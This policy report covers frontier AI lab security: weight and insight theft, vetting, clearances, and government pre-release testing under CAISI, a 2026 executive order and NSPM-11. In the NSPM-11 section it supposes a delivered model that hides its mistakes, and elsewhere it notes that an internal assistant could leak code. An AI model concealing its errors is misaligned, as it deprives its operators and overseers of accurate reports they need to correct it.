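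A limit on outgoing data works as a defence only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. This is plausible for a model used by a few thousand researchers but harder for one that serves millions of customers. A lab can reduce the output by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by having the most capable model only answer very short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full reply. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so compression lets a lab tighten the limit without cutting off its users.

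A network limit does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, which is one reason for the escorts and the rule of two. It also hinders training a model across several sites, which must constantly exchange large updates. The draft would require them to send anything above the limit on encrypted drives, and it acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. RAND's experts had already argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

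### Why research ideas are harder to protect

A ten-kilobyte note describing a new training method is 80,000 bits long, so sending it out of the lab at one megabit per second would take less than a tenth of a second. To make the transfer take 93 days, the lab would have to slow the connection to one bit every hundred seconds, which is too slow for anyone to work.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), studied the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable, including the attention mechanism behind today's language models, are small enough to leak in a casual conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who stole the latest methods could save years of work.

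Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods are therefore most useful to a state that already has strong labs, such as China, and less useful to a terrorist group.

The second report lists 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the first. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of an employee and getting it from a former employee. Experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs because they depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A lab's own AI assistant can also leak information if it has read the whole codebase and answers a question from someone who should not know the answer.

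Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels for protecting insights, based on dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, much as OpenAI does with its information tents. At the fourth, a lab would restrict foreign travel, plant false information to trace leaks, and require staff to take holidays so that irregularities surface while they are away. At the fifth, nobody in a top compartment may work in another, all work on the protected ideas happens at approved sites, and some researchers might have to live there. Intelligence experts mostly considered protections such as soundproofing and signal shielding essential against states, while some commercial cybersecurity experts doubted they were worth the cost.

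Protecting weights mainly changes the data centre and the work of people with access to it, while protecting ideas changes how all the researchers live and whom they may talk to. Protecting ideas also hampers research directly, because new work often combines ideas from different teams. A lab could guard its weights at level four and its ideas at level two, accepting that some of its methods will leak.

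### Where the labs stand

Public estimates of the labs' security rest on judgement rather than audits. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that many organisations already had much of the recommended protection in place, especially at the lower levels. RAND also noted that the weights of one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked, from Meta and the French company Mistral. In the 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting insights. They thought a developer could probably reach the third level and still be recognisable as a company.

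Gladstone AI took a much harsher view in its April 2025 report. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), Gladstone described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and Chinese intelligence capabilities that probably already gave access to weights and architectures. Arnold does not name a stolen model, however. He believes that Gladstone had extraordinary inside access, and he uses its findings to argue for much stricter state control.

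The Hacktron researchers' break-in at OpenAI is a rough check on these estimates, because a team of three is closer to RAND's second or third class of attacker than to its fifth. The researchers are known to have reached only shared code, so the break-in suggests that ideas are weakly protected but reveals little about how well the weights are protected.

The labs' own commitments were vague for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tie security to how dangerous a model is, but RAND found in 2024 that such policies had not yet defined concrete security plans. IFP, the Institute for Progress, later compared two companies' commitments in an essay by people who had worked on RAND's levels:

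- Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. That level does not cover insiders, although Google's best-known theft case, that of Linwei Ding, involved one.
- OpenAI committed to no concrete measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

IFP does not date these policies, and companies revise them, so they may have changed by late 2026. IFP says the commitments are weak because a lab bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it pays for security that they skip.

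Some labs have at least helped design stronger protection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, contributed to the SL5 Standard. But according to the draft, their contributions do not imply endorsement, and it contains no promise from either company to meet the standard.

### What only a state can supply

A company could build much of SL5 with enough money and time. For other parts, the draft proposes private substitutes but says the government's versions may be better.

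| Need | What a company can do alone | What the state could add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Disclosure forms, interviews and lawful private records | Shared information, classified contracts or new legal powers |
| Encryption between sites | Two commercial devices from different suppliers | Type 1 encryptors, certified by the NSA |
| Trustworthy chips | Inspections, contract terms and several suppliers | The Trusted Foundry programme for secure manufacturing |
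| Approval of buildings | Certification by the company's own security chief | Government accreditation |
| Testing | Hired experts who attack the system | Teams with the tools of an intelligence agency |
| Warning of attacks | Commercial reports and its own monitoring | Classified intelligence on foreign operations |

Thiergart and colleagues treat several of these as open questions, including whether private vetting can ever be good enough and whether a company's approval of its own building gives real assurance. A company cannot meet some needs on its own. It cannot lawfully collect intelligence as the NSA does, and its guards could not stop the "military takeover" on RAND's list.

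Type 1 encryptors are available to government bodies and their contractors, and private companies can use the Trusted Foundry only if they are government contractors. A lab that wants the best protection therefore has a reason to become a defence supplier, even if it has no interest in military sales. The security partnerships in the White House memorandum of June 2026 may offer another way to get this protection.

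IFP proposes going much further, with a national AI security sprint lasting two or three years and coordinated by the White House. It aims to have SL5 ready in case it becomes necessary, without requiring labs to adopt it at once. DARPA, the military research agency, would develop ways to harden software and prove it correct. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from, and chip companies would get help using protective technology that the government has so far been reluctant to share. Every three months, teams led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

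The most expensive part is a data centre at SL5. It would begin as a small pilot that runs models but does not train them. The pilot could also take in a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. A lab could keep legal ownership of a model housed there.

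Agencies that help a lab by testing its defences also learn how to get past them, a risk the proposal does not address. A lab that accepts this help has to trust its own government not to use that knowledge. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief in its analysis, but warns that weights will be much harder for labs to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

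### Heavily guarded but civilian

Heavy security does not by itself make a lab military, and most of the SL5 Standard would not do so. Banks and chip plants have guards, restricted areas and vetted staff, yet they remain private businesses that sell to civilian customers. Requirements such as windowless walls do not determine what a company trains, and the draft lets the company decide which of its models need this protection. Even the vetting has a civilian precedent, since IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, as a model for special rules on screening staff.

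But these industries do not show that a company can keep out a determined foreign state while remaining fully independent of its own government. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure, and RAND lists nuclear power plants among past victims. A bank can tolerate that risk partly because it can often reverse a fraudulent payment or restore its records from a backup, but a lab cannot undo the copying of its weights. Government control does not guarantee security either, since RAND's list also includes US intelligence agencies.

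The comparison with a bank is weakest where officials would take over decisions about people and information. Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project may not be necessary, but for high-risk models he wants federal clearances, government-audited data centres and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Officials would then decide who could work on such a model and what its researchers could publish. Even if no law required these measures, a lab could lose much of its independence if it came to rely on government vetting, NSA equipment and a federal data centre. In a dispute over how the armed forces may use its models, it would be opposing the government that owns the data centre where they run.

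## National-security hiring, clearances and the vetting of staff

A lab's staff can tie it to the national-security agencies in several ways. These ties give the government very different amounts of control, though together they can look like a merger of the labs with the state. A former official who joins a lab brings advice and contacts. An executive who takes a commission in the Army Reserve must give the Army some of his time and obey orders while on duty. An employee who receives a personnel clearance, a government decision that a named person may see classified information, accepts a lifelong duty of secrecy.

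### Former officials at the labs

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which at the time made recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) presented him as an expert who would help protect its training computers, model weights and customer data. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, saw the appointment as a betrayal and wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). Responsible Statecraft accused the company of using safety concerns to push the appointment through.

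Snowden wrote the day after the announcement, so he was judging Nakasone's career, not his conduct on the board. A former NSA director is probably more willing than most board members to accept the government's view of a threat. But Nakasone has no duty to follow his old agency's wishes, and he is one of several board members.

Other recruits work on the company's own security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. These hires answer to the company and know how foreign intelligence services recruit, but they may also bring habits from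 their old agencies, such as treating a colleague's relatives abroad as a risk to manage.

A third group deals with government as a customer and a regulator. Sasha Baker, a senior Pentagon policy official under President Biden, heads national-security policy at OpenAI, and Katrina Mulligan leads national-security work in its government business. Both spoke at a company-wide meeting about OpenAI's Pentagon deal in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

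In November 2026 OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier. OpenAI says he will advise on national-security uses of AI, particularly among US allies, and help its teams understand what security institutions need. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who sees a continuing effort to win government business by hiring senior officials. The article also raises possible conflicts of interest. As Army Secretary, Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a policy that could benefit OpenAI. But he left after reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, so he is unlikely to be acting for the Pentagon's leadership inside the company.

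Anthropic has recruited just as widely. In 2025 it created a national-security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA; Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons; and Christopher Fonzone, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, counts three former National Security Council staff among Anthropic's employees. In February 2026 Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term, joined the board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* notes that the appointment followed a public quarrel between the company and David Sacks, then the President's AI adviser.

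Two weeks later, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed. The administration cancelled the company's government contracts and labelled it a national-security risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. The former officials Anthropic had hired could explain how Washington works, but they could not protect the company from these measures. Hiring them had not made Anthropic obedient either, since it rejected the Pentagon's terms with all of them in place. By August the company was advertising for a head of national-security sales, which The American Prospect took as a sign that the dispute might be ending.

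The movement of staff may change the government more than the labs. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, told Axios he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who worked under two administrations at CAISI, which tests frontier models for the government, has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Academics and policy experts worry that this brain drain will affect future regulation, according to Financial News (2026).

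The White House was losing expertise in any case. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June 2026 that the AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave. An administration with few specialists has to rely on the labs for advice about the labs themselves. When labs hire former officials in that situation, they gain influence over the state, which is nearly the opposite of a military takeover of the labs.

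### Technologists in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They formed Detachment 201, which the Army also calls its Executive Innovation Corps, and serve part-time as advisers on adopting commercial technology. Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew had been its chief research officer before becoming an adviser to another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The other two were Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir.

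A commission imposes stronger obligations than a consulting contract. An officer swears an oath to the Constitution, is subject to military law while on duty and can be ordered to report for active service. An executive who holds a commission may therefore have to obey a commander on some days and a chief executive on others. But these obligations apply only to the individual, so the Army could not use Weil's commission to make OpenAI train a model or hand over its weights.

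The more immediate problem is that officers whose companies sell AI are advising the Army on how to use it. The Army can keep an officer out of a particular purchase from his employer, but his interest is harder to remove from general advice that the Army should buy more commercial technology.

The detachment has only four part-time members, so it gives the Army very little control over any lab. If hundreds of researchers held commissions, the government could call up much of a lab's staff in a crisis and put them under military command without taking over the company.

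### How a person gets a clearance

Each engineer at a lab needs a security clearance to see classified government information, even if a former general sits on the lab's board. Clearances have three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in compartments, which require further approval.

1. The company sponsors the employee. Nobody can apply alone. The company must itself have a facility clearance, which allows it to hold classified contracts, and must show that the employee's work requires access to secrets.
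2. The employee completes a long questionnaire about up to ten years of addresses and jobs, along with foreign relatives, travel, debts, drug use and criminal record.
3. Investigators check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most company staff. It searches police, court and credit records, and for higher levels it interviews the applicant and people who know them.
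4. Government officials decide. They apply thirteen guidelines, covering matters such as foreign influence and financial trouble, and resolve doubts in favour of national security. An employee facing refusal usually receives written reasons and can ask for a hearing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, courts have rarely second-guessed the judgement itself.
5. The employee signs a secrecy agreement. Even then, they may see only the secrets they need for their work.
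6. The government keeps checking. Automated searches look for new arrests or debts, and the employee must report certain foreign contacts and travel.

The duty of secrecy continues after the employee leaves the job and the clearance lapses. People with access to compartmented intelligence also agree to submit writing on related subjects for government review before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. Reviewers may remove only classified material, but a former employee still has to submit the work and wait for the review.

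A cleared engineer at a lab may be unable to tell an uncleared manager why a model failed on a classified task. The government can also take someone off classified work against the company's wishes by withdrawing their clearance. Clearances have little effect on the rest of the lab as long as only a few people do classified work in a separate team, but the effect would be much greater if the lab's main research became classified.

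### Vetting and the problem of foreign staff

Labs also vet people for access to their own assets, such as weights and unreleased models. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, it warned of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and of foreign states or competitors pressuring staff after they join. Identity checks during hiring can catch impostors, but they can't detect whether an employee will later be coerced, for example through blackmail.

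Company vetting differs from security clearance, though both may involve questions about debts and relatives abroad. A company that vets an employee is deciding whether to trust them with its own property, and the employee takes on no special duty to the state. Export law adds another kind of permission. Under its deemed-export rule, a company may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, even if the technology never leaves the country. Lawfare considers this rule the likely basis for the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic.

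| | Personnel clearance | Company vetting | Deemed-export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government | The company | The government |
| What it allows | Access to classified information needed for a job | Access to weights, code or unreleased models | Release of controlled technology to one foreign person |
| Foreign nationals | Almost always ineligible | Can pass | Need one unless an exception applies |
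| Duty afterwards | Secrecy for life | Terms of the employment contract | Conditions of the licence |

The government normally clears only US citizens. It can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to classified material, but not to Top Secret material. A lab that required clearances for its most important work would therefore have to exclude many of the people now doing it.

Nobody outside the labs knows how many of their staff a citizenship rule would exclude, because the companies do not publish the figures. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a count by MacroPolo, a think-tank project, in which 38 per cent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences,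 including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China. Neither figure measures the share a citizenship rule would exclude, because the 70 per cent includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and the conference count covers researchers worldwide. The figures do show that a rule against foreigners would affect far more than a marginal group.

Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, while clearance rules treat them as foreigners. Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan were both permanent residents, so the deemed-export rule would not have kept either man away from his employer's technology. A clearance requirement would have excluded both, but also every permanent resident among their colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

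### Sorting staff by risk

Just Security proposes vetting people according to the harm they could do. Its model is the technology control plan, a document in which defence contractors, chipmakers and universities set out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. A lab would apply progressively stricter checks:

- For most employees, it would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government restriction lists.
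- For people who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, it would also review their foreign contacts.
- For the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards, it would add a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an assessment based on the government's clearance guidelines.

The review of contacts comes from US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not necessarily exclude someone. It checks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. Just Security also recommends that labs record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. A log of opened files would miss controlled information that a model generates but no file contains.

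For a Chinese researcher, this review could differ little from a ban. Someone who grew up in China may visit their parents every year and call them every week, and a strict reviewer could count all of that against them. The review is fairer than a ban only if reviewers can tell ordinary family contact from signs of pressure or divided interests. The timing of the review also matters, because Ding had been at Google for years before he began copying files, and a check at hiring might have found nothing.

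The law also limits how a lab can vet staff by itself. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. In California, where most frontier labs are based, an employer that commissions an outside investigation must describe its scope to the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

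Just Security proposes building on the vetting help that the White House memorandum of June 2026 offers labs. Officials could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state requirements for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

This would ease the lab's legal problem by giving officials more say over its staff. Few companies would overrule an unfavourable recommendation about someone with access to their weights, even if they were free to. The employee could also have fewer protections than a person refused a clearance, who usually gets reasons and a hearing. A fair version would have to let the employee challenge the recommendation, perhaps before an official who can see the secret evidence.

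Some officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The order to Anthropic briefly had the same effect on the company's foreign staff. A ban would be easier to run than a system of individual judgements, and it would remove some spies. But labs would also lose researchers whom China is trying to recruit, and a ban would do nothing about disloyal Americans.

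Jason Ross Arnold's plan for federal clearances on high-risk models would exclude nearly as many people, unless the government relaxed its citizenship rule. Licensing foreign employees individually would exclude fewer but is slow, because each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. There are exceptions for some partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals.

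Even the risk-based proposal cannot entirely avoid considering nationality. Some model outputs may count as technical data about weapons, and the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for such data. Just Security accepts that labs may have to exclude them from certain weapons tests, however well they do in vetting. The proposal is still the best of these options because it limits the exclusion to a few tasks and leaves most research open. Its weakness is that a lab would depend on the government to use its new influence with restraint.

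### Staff who object

Some employees do not want their lab tied to the armed forces at all. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

OpenAI's staff had less effect in 2026. Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models in classified settings. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the rush had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", answered questions in public and announced additions to the agreement. The next day Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, resigned a few days later.

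A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint says Kalinowski and Schwarzer both cited values and principles, but only Kalinowski clearly blamed the contract. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Schwarzer's post, as quoted in the report, praised Anthropic's talent and values and did not mention the Pentagon. Both resigned after Altman had announced the changes, so their resignations cannot have caused the changes, although wider anger among staff and customers may have. OpenAI kept the contract, which it said ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

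Staff at rival labs also supported Anthropic when it sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Mint reported that 37 people who worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind submitted a brief in its favour. They supported a competitor's right to refuse terms that their own employers might have to consider.

Researchers have some power in these disputes because they can easily find another job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that his company lost only two employees to Meta's 2025 recruitment drive, while OpenAI lost several dozen. He credits Anthropic's values, though he has an obvious interest in that explanation. Still, a lab whose best people can leave within a week has to take their objections more seriously than an arms manufacturer would.

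Clearances would weaken this check. Kalinowski could explain her resignation because the disputed terms were being publicly debated. An employee who objected to what a model had done on a classified network could also resign, and could complain through approved channels to an inspector general or Congress. But they could not lawfully tell the public or uncleared colleagues what they had seen.

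## Government access to unreleased models and to the labs themselves

Officials can learn what a lab has built by testing its models before release, without giving its engineers security clearances. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has agreements with the labs to do this. In June 2026, an executive order added a second route, led by the NSA.

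### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary version is trained to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, so its answers reveal little about whether it could help. Testing a version that does not refuse shows roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do with a jailbreak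 (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

CAISI's staff look at risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and they may test in classified environments, according to an HPCwire item reposted by Pixelmind AI. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, a tester may have to compare it with secret information. But a classified network with no outside connection may need its own copy of the model, which would be especially dangerous to lose if its safeguards had been removed. The results may also be classified, in which case most of the researchers who trained the model could not learn exactly what it did.

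### The 30-day preview

The executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian agency for cybersecurity, develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
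2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

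The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order sets no interval between that release and the public one, so officials could see a model months before ordinary customers do. Officials also help decide who gets access next. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, though CAISI could still test it. For cyber, the order moves the main decision from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency within the Department of War. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only one of the parties consulted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

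The same draft allowed the government up to 90 days, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that administration officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order rule out such a system, since neither authorises mandatory licensing or mandatory approval before release.

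*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it builds. The firm also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, but CAISI had signed agreements a month earlier. The new elements are the NSA's role and the secret threshold.

Companies have reasons to take part anyway. OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). TechTarget warned that participation might become an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. The framework was due on 1 August. Four days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while technology giants pitched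 ideas to keep their federal contracts. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc".

### Early access and secret criteria

Governments have good reasons to want early access. A lab can measure how well its model finds flaws in software, but it does not know which flaws foreign intelligence services already exploit or which military systems are most exposed. A government tester also has no product to sell, so its results are a check on the developer's own claims. And if a model can find thousands of flaws, defenders need time to fix them before attackers get a similar model. The order therefore creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models in some cases.

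The NSA has a reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most.

RUSI objects that outsiders cannot see who sets the tiers of access or by what criteria, and that those who are excluded have no recourse. The order gives developers no way to appeal against the NSA director's decision. This has little legal effect while the scheme is voluntary, but the commercial effect may be considerable. Being a trusted partner could help a company win contracts, and a company that the government has just designated a supply-chain risk would find it very hard to refuse to cooperate. Because the industry has no common standard for access, each lab has to negotiate with the government alone.

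RUSI also expects allies to resent the United States previewing models before they do. Anthropic widened access to Mythos partly to make amends with European organisations, and announced this on the day the White House published the order. Ten days later the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed that foreign users could lose a model overnight. RUSI thinks such restrictions will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese.

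It also questions how much a test before release can reveal. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. By Anthropic's account, the group used a commercially available model with custom software built around it. A 30-day test of the model alone could miss what skilled operators would add later.

The European alternative is more open, with published rules that make access easier to contest. But publishing rules does not by itself make access deep enough to be useful. Labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also their regulator, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

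RUSI's argument is convincing about the criteria but weaker about the tests. The government could say which kinds of ability count towards designation, how many models it has designated and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the test questions secret.

The NSA both spies and defends, so it has conflicting uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. It can report a flaw so that the vendor can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use, which leaves the specific limits to be set in the arrangements with developers.

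### What NSPM-11 requires

The executive order concerns unreleased models. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum signed three days later, mainly concerns AI that the national-security agencies buy or build, but several of its provisions affect the labs' premises and staff.

| Provision | What agencies must do | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c) Control of fielded systems | Ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without approval | None |
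| 3(b) Contracts | End contracts and subcontracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | None |
| 3(d) Classified annex | Issue secret provisions on sensitive matters | 3 September |
| 4(a) Procurement | Revise buying rules to bring in the most advanced models quickly from several suppliers | 3 October |
| 4(b) Computing | Plan high-security computing facilities and a test range | 3 September |
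| 4(c) Security partnerships | Help willing companies protect their technology | 3 October |
| 4(f) Exchanges | Start sharing data and models between agencies | 3 October |
| 5(b) Talent reserve | Start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government | 3 October |
| 5(e) and 5(f) Assurance | Write baseline security practices and standard methods for testing AI | 3 October |

The memorandum mentions publication only for the last of these items, and only after a White House review, so a lack of announcements would not show that agencies had missed the deadlines. Some deadlines are also easy to meet formally without much progress. For the talent reserve, agencies only had to "initiate efforts" by 3 October, and the computing facilities depend on money from Congress.

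The control clause in 2(c) could affect safety as well as bargaining. Suppose a lab discovers that a model it has delivered to the armed forces sometimes hides its mistakes. With a commercial customer, the lab could withdraw the model or replace it with a corrected version. But the clause requires government approval for any material change, so officials could keep the old version running because a mission depends on it. The clause has an understandable purpose, which is to prevent soldiers from losing a tool in battle because a supplier has changed its mind, but it would apply equally to a supplier that has found a dangerous fault.

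Agencies can grant exceptions to the termination rule in 3(b) for up to a year, for example to test a company's models or share threat intelligence with it. They must report each exception to two presidential assistants within 30 days. A company could lose its military sales, and the same agencies could still test its models.

The security partnerships in 4(c) may also include defences against distillation and joint security research that private firms cannot do alone. The memorandum does not specify who would make the final decision when staff are vetted, what standard officials would apply or how an employee could challenge the outcome. These details determine how much influence the government would gain over a lab's workforce.

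The computing roadmap in 4(b) concerns facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". These could reduce the agencies' dependence on private data centres. They could also bring models under government guard, much as IFP's proposed SL5 data centre would. The exchanges in 4(f) are meant to give several agencies access to the same models. A lab that negotiated terms with one agency would need to ensure that those terms also bind the others.

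Under the memorandum, the talent reserve would consist of "non-governmental AI talent" who would support federal work on AI and national security as needed. Researchers at the frontier labs are obvious candidates. The memorandum leaves choices such as whether members could refuse a call and whether they would need clearances to the government's personnel office. Those choices would determine whether the reserve resembles a list of consultants or the Army's Detachment 201.

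*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations by former officials Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is trying to manage its dependence on a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. In his view, it does this by offering labs contracts and help with security, keeping several suppliers so that none has too much leverage, and building its own means of testing what it buys. He thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to make that decision.

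Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, sees more continuity between the memorandum and President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He questions whether this administration will honour the memorandum's language on accountability. The privacy group EPIC is blunter, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

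For the systems agencies buy, Nguyen is right that the new approach brings testing "in-house", whereas Biden's relied on NIST. The intelligence agencies have joined the civilian testers of unreleased models without replacing them, since CAISI is still part of NIST and gained three new partners in May.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the terms. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

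Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is a vice chair, and two other officials, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, share the leadership. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Trump said the Force would consult widely, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies as those it would consult.

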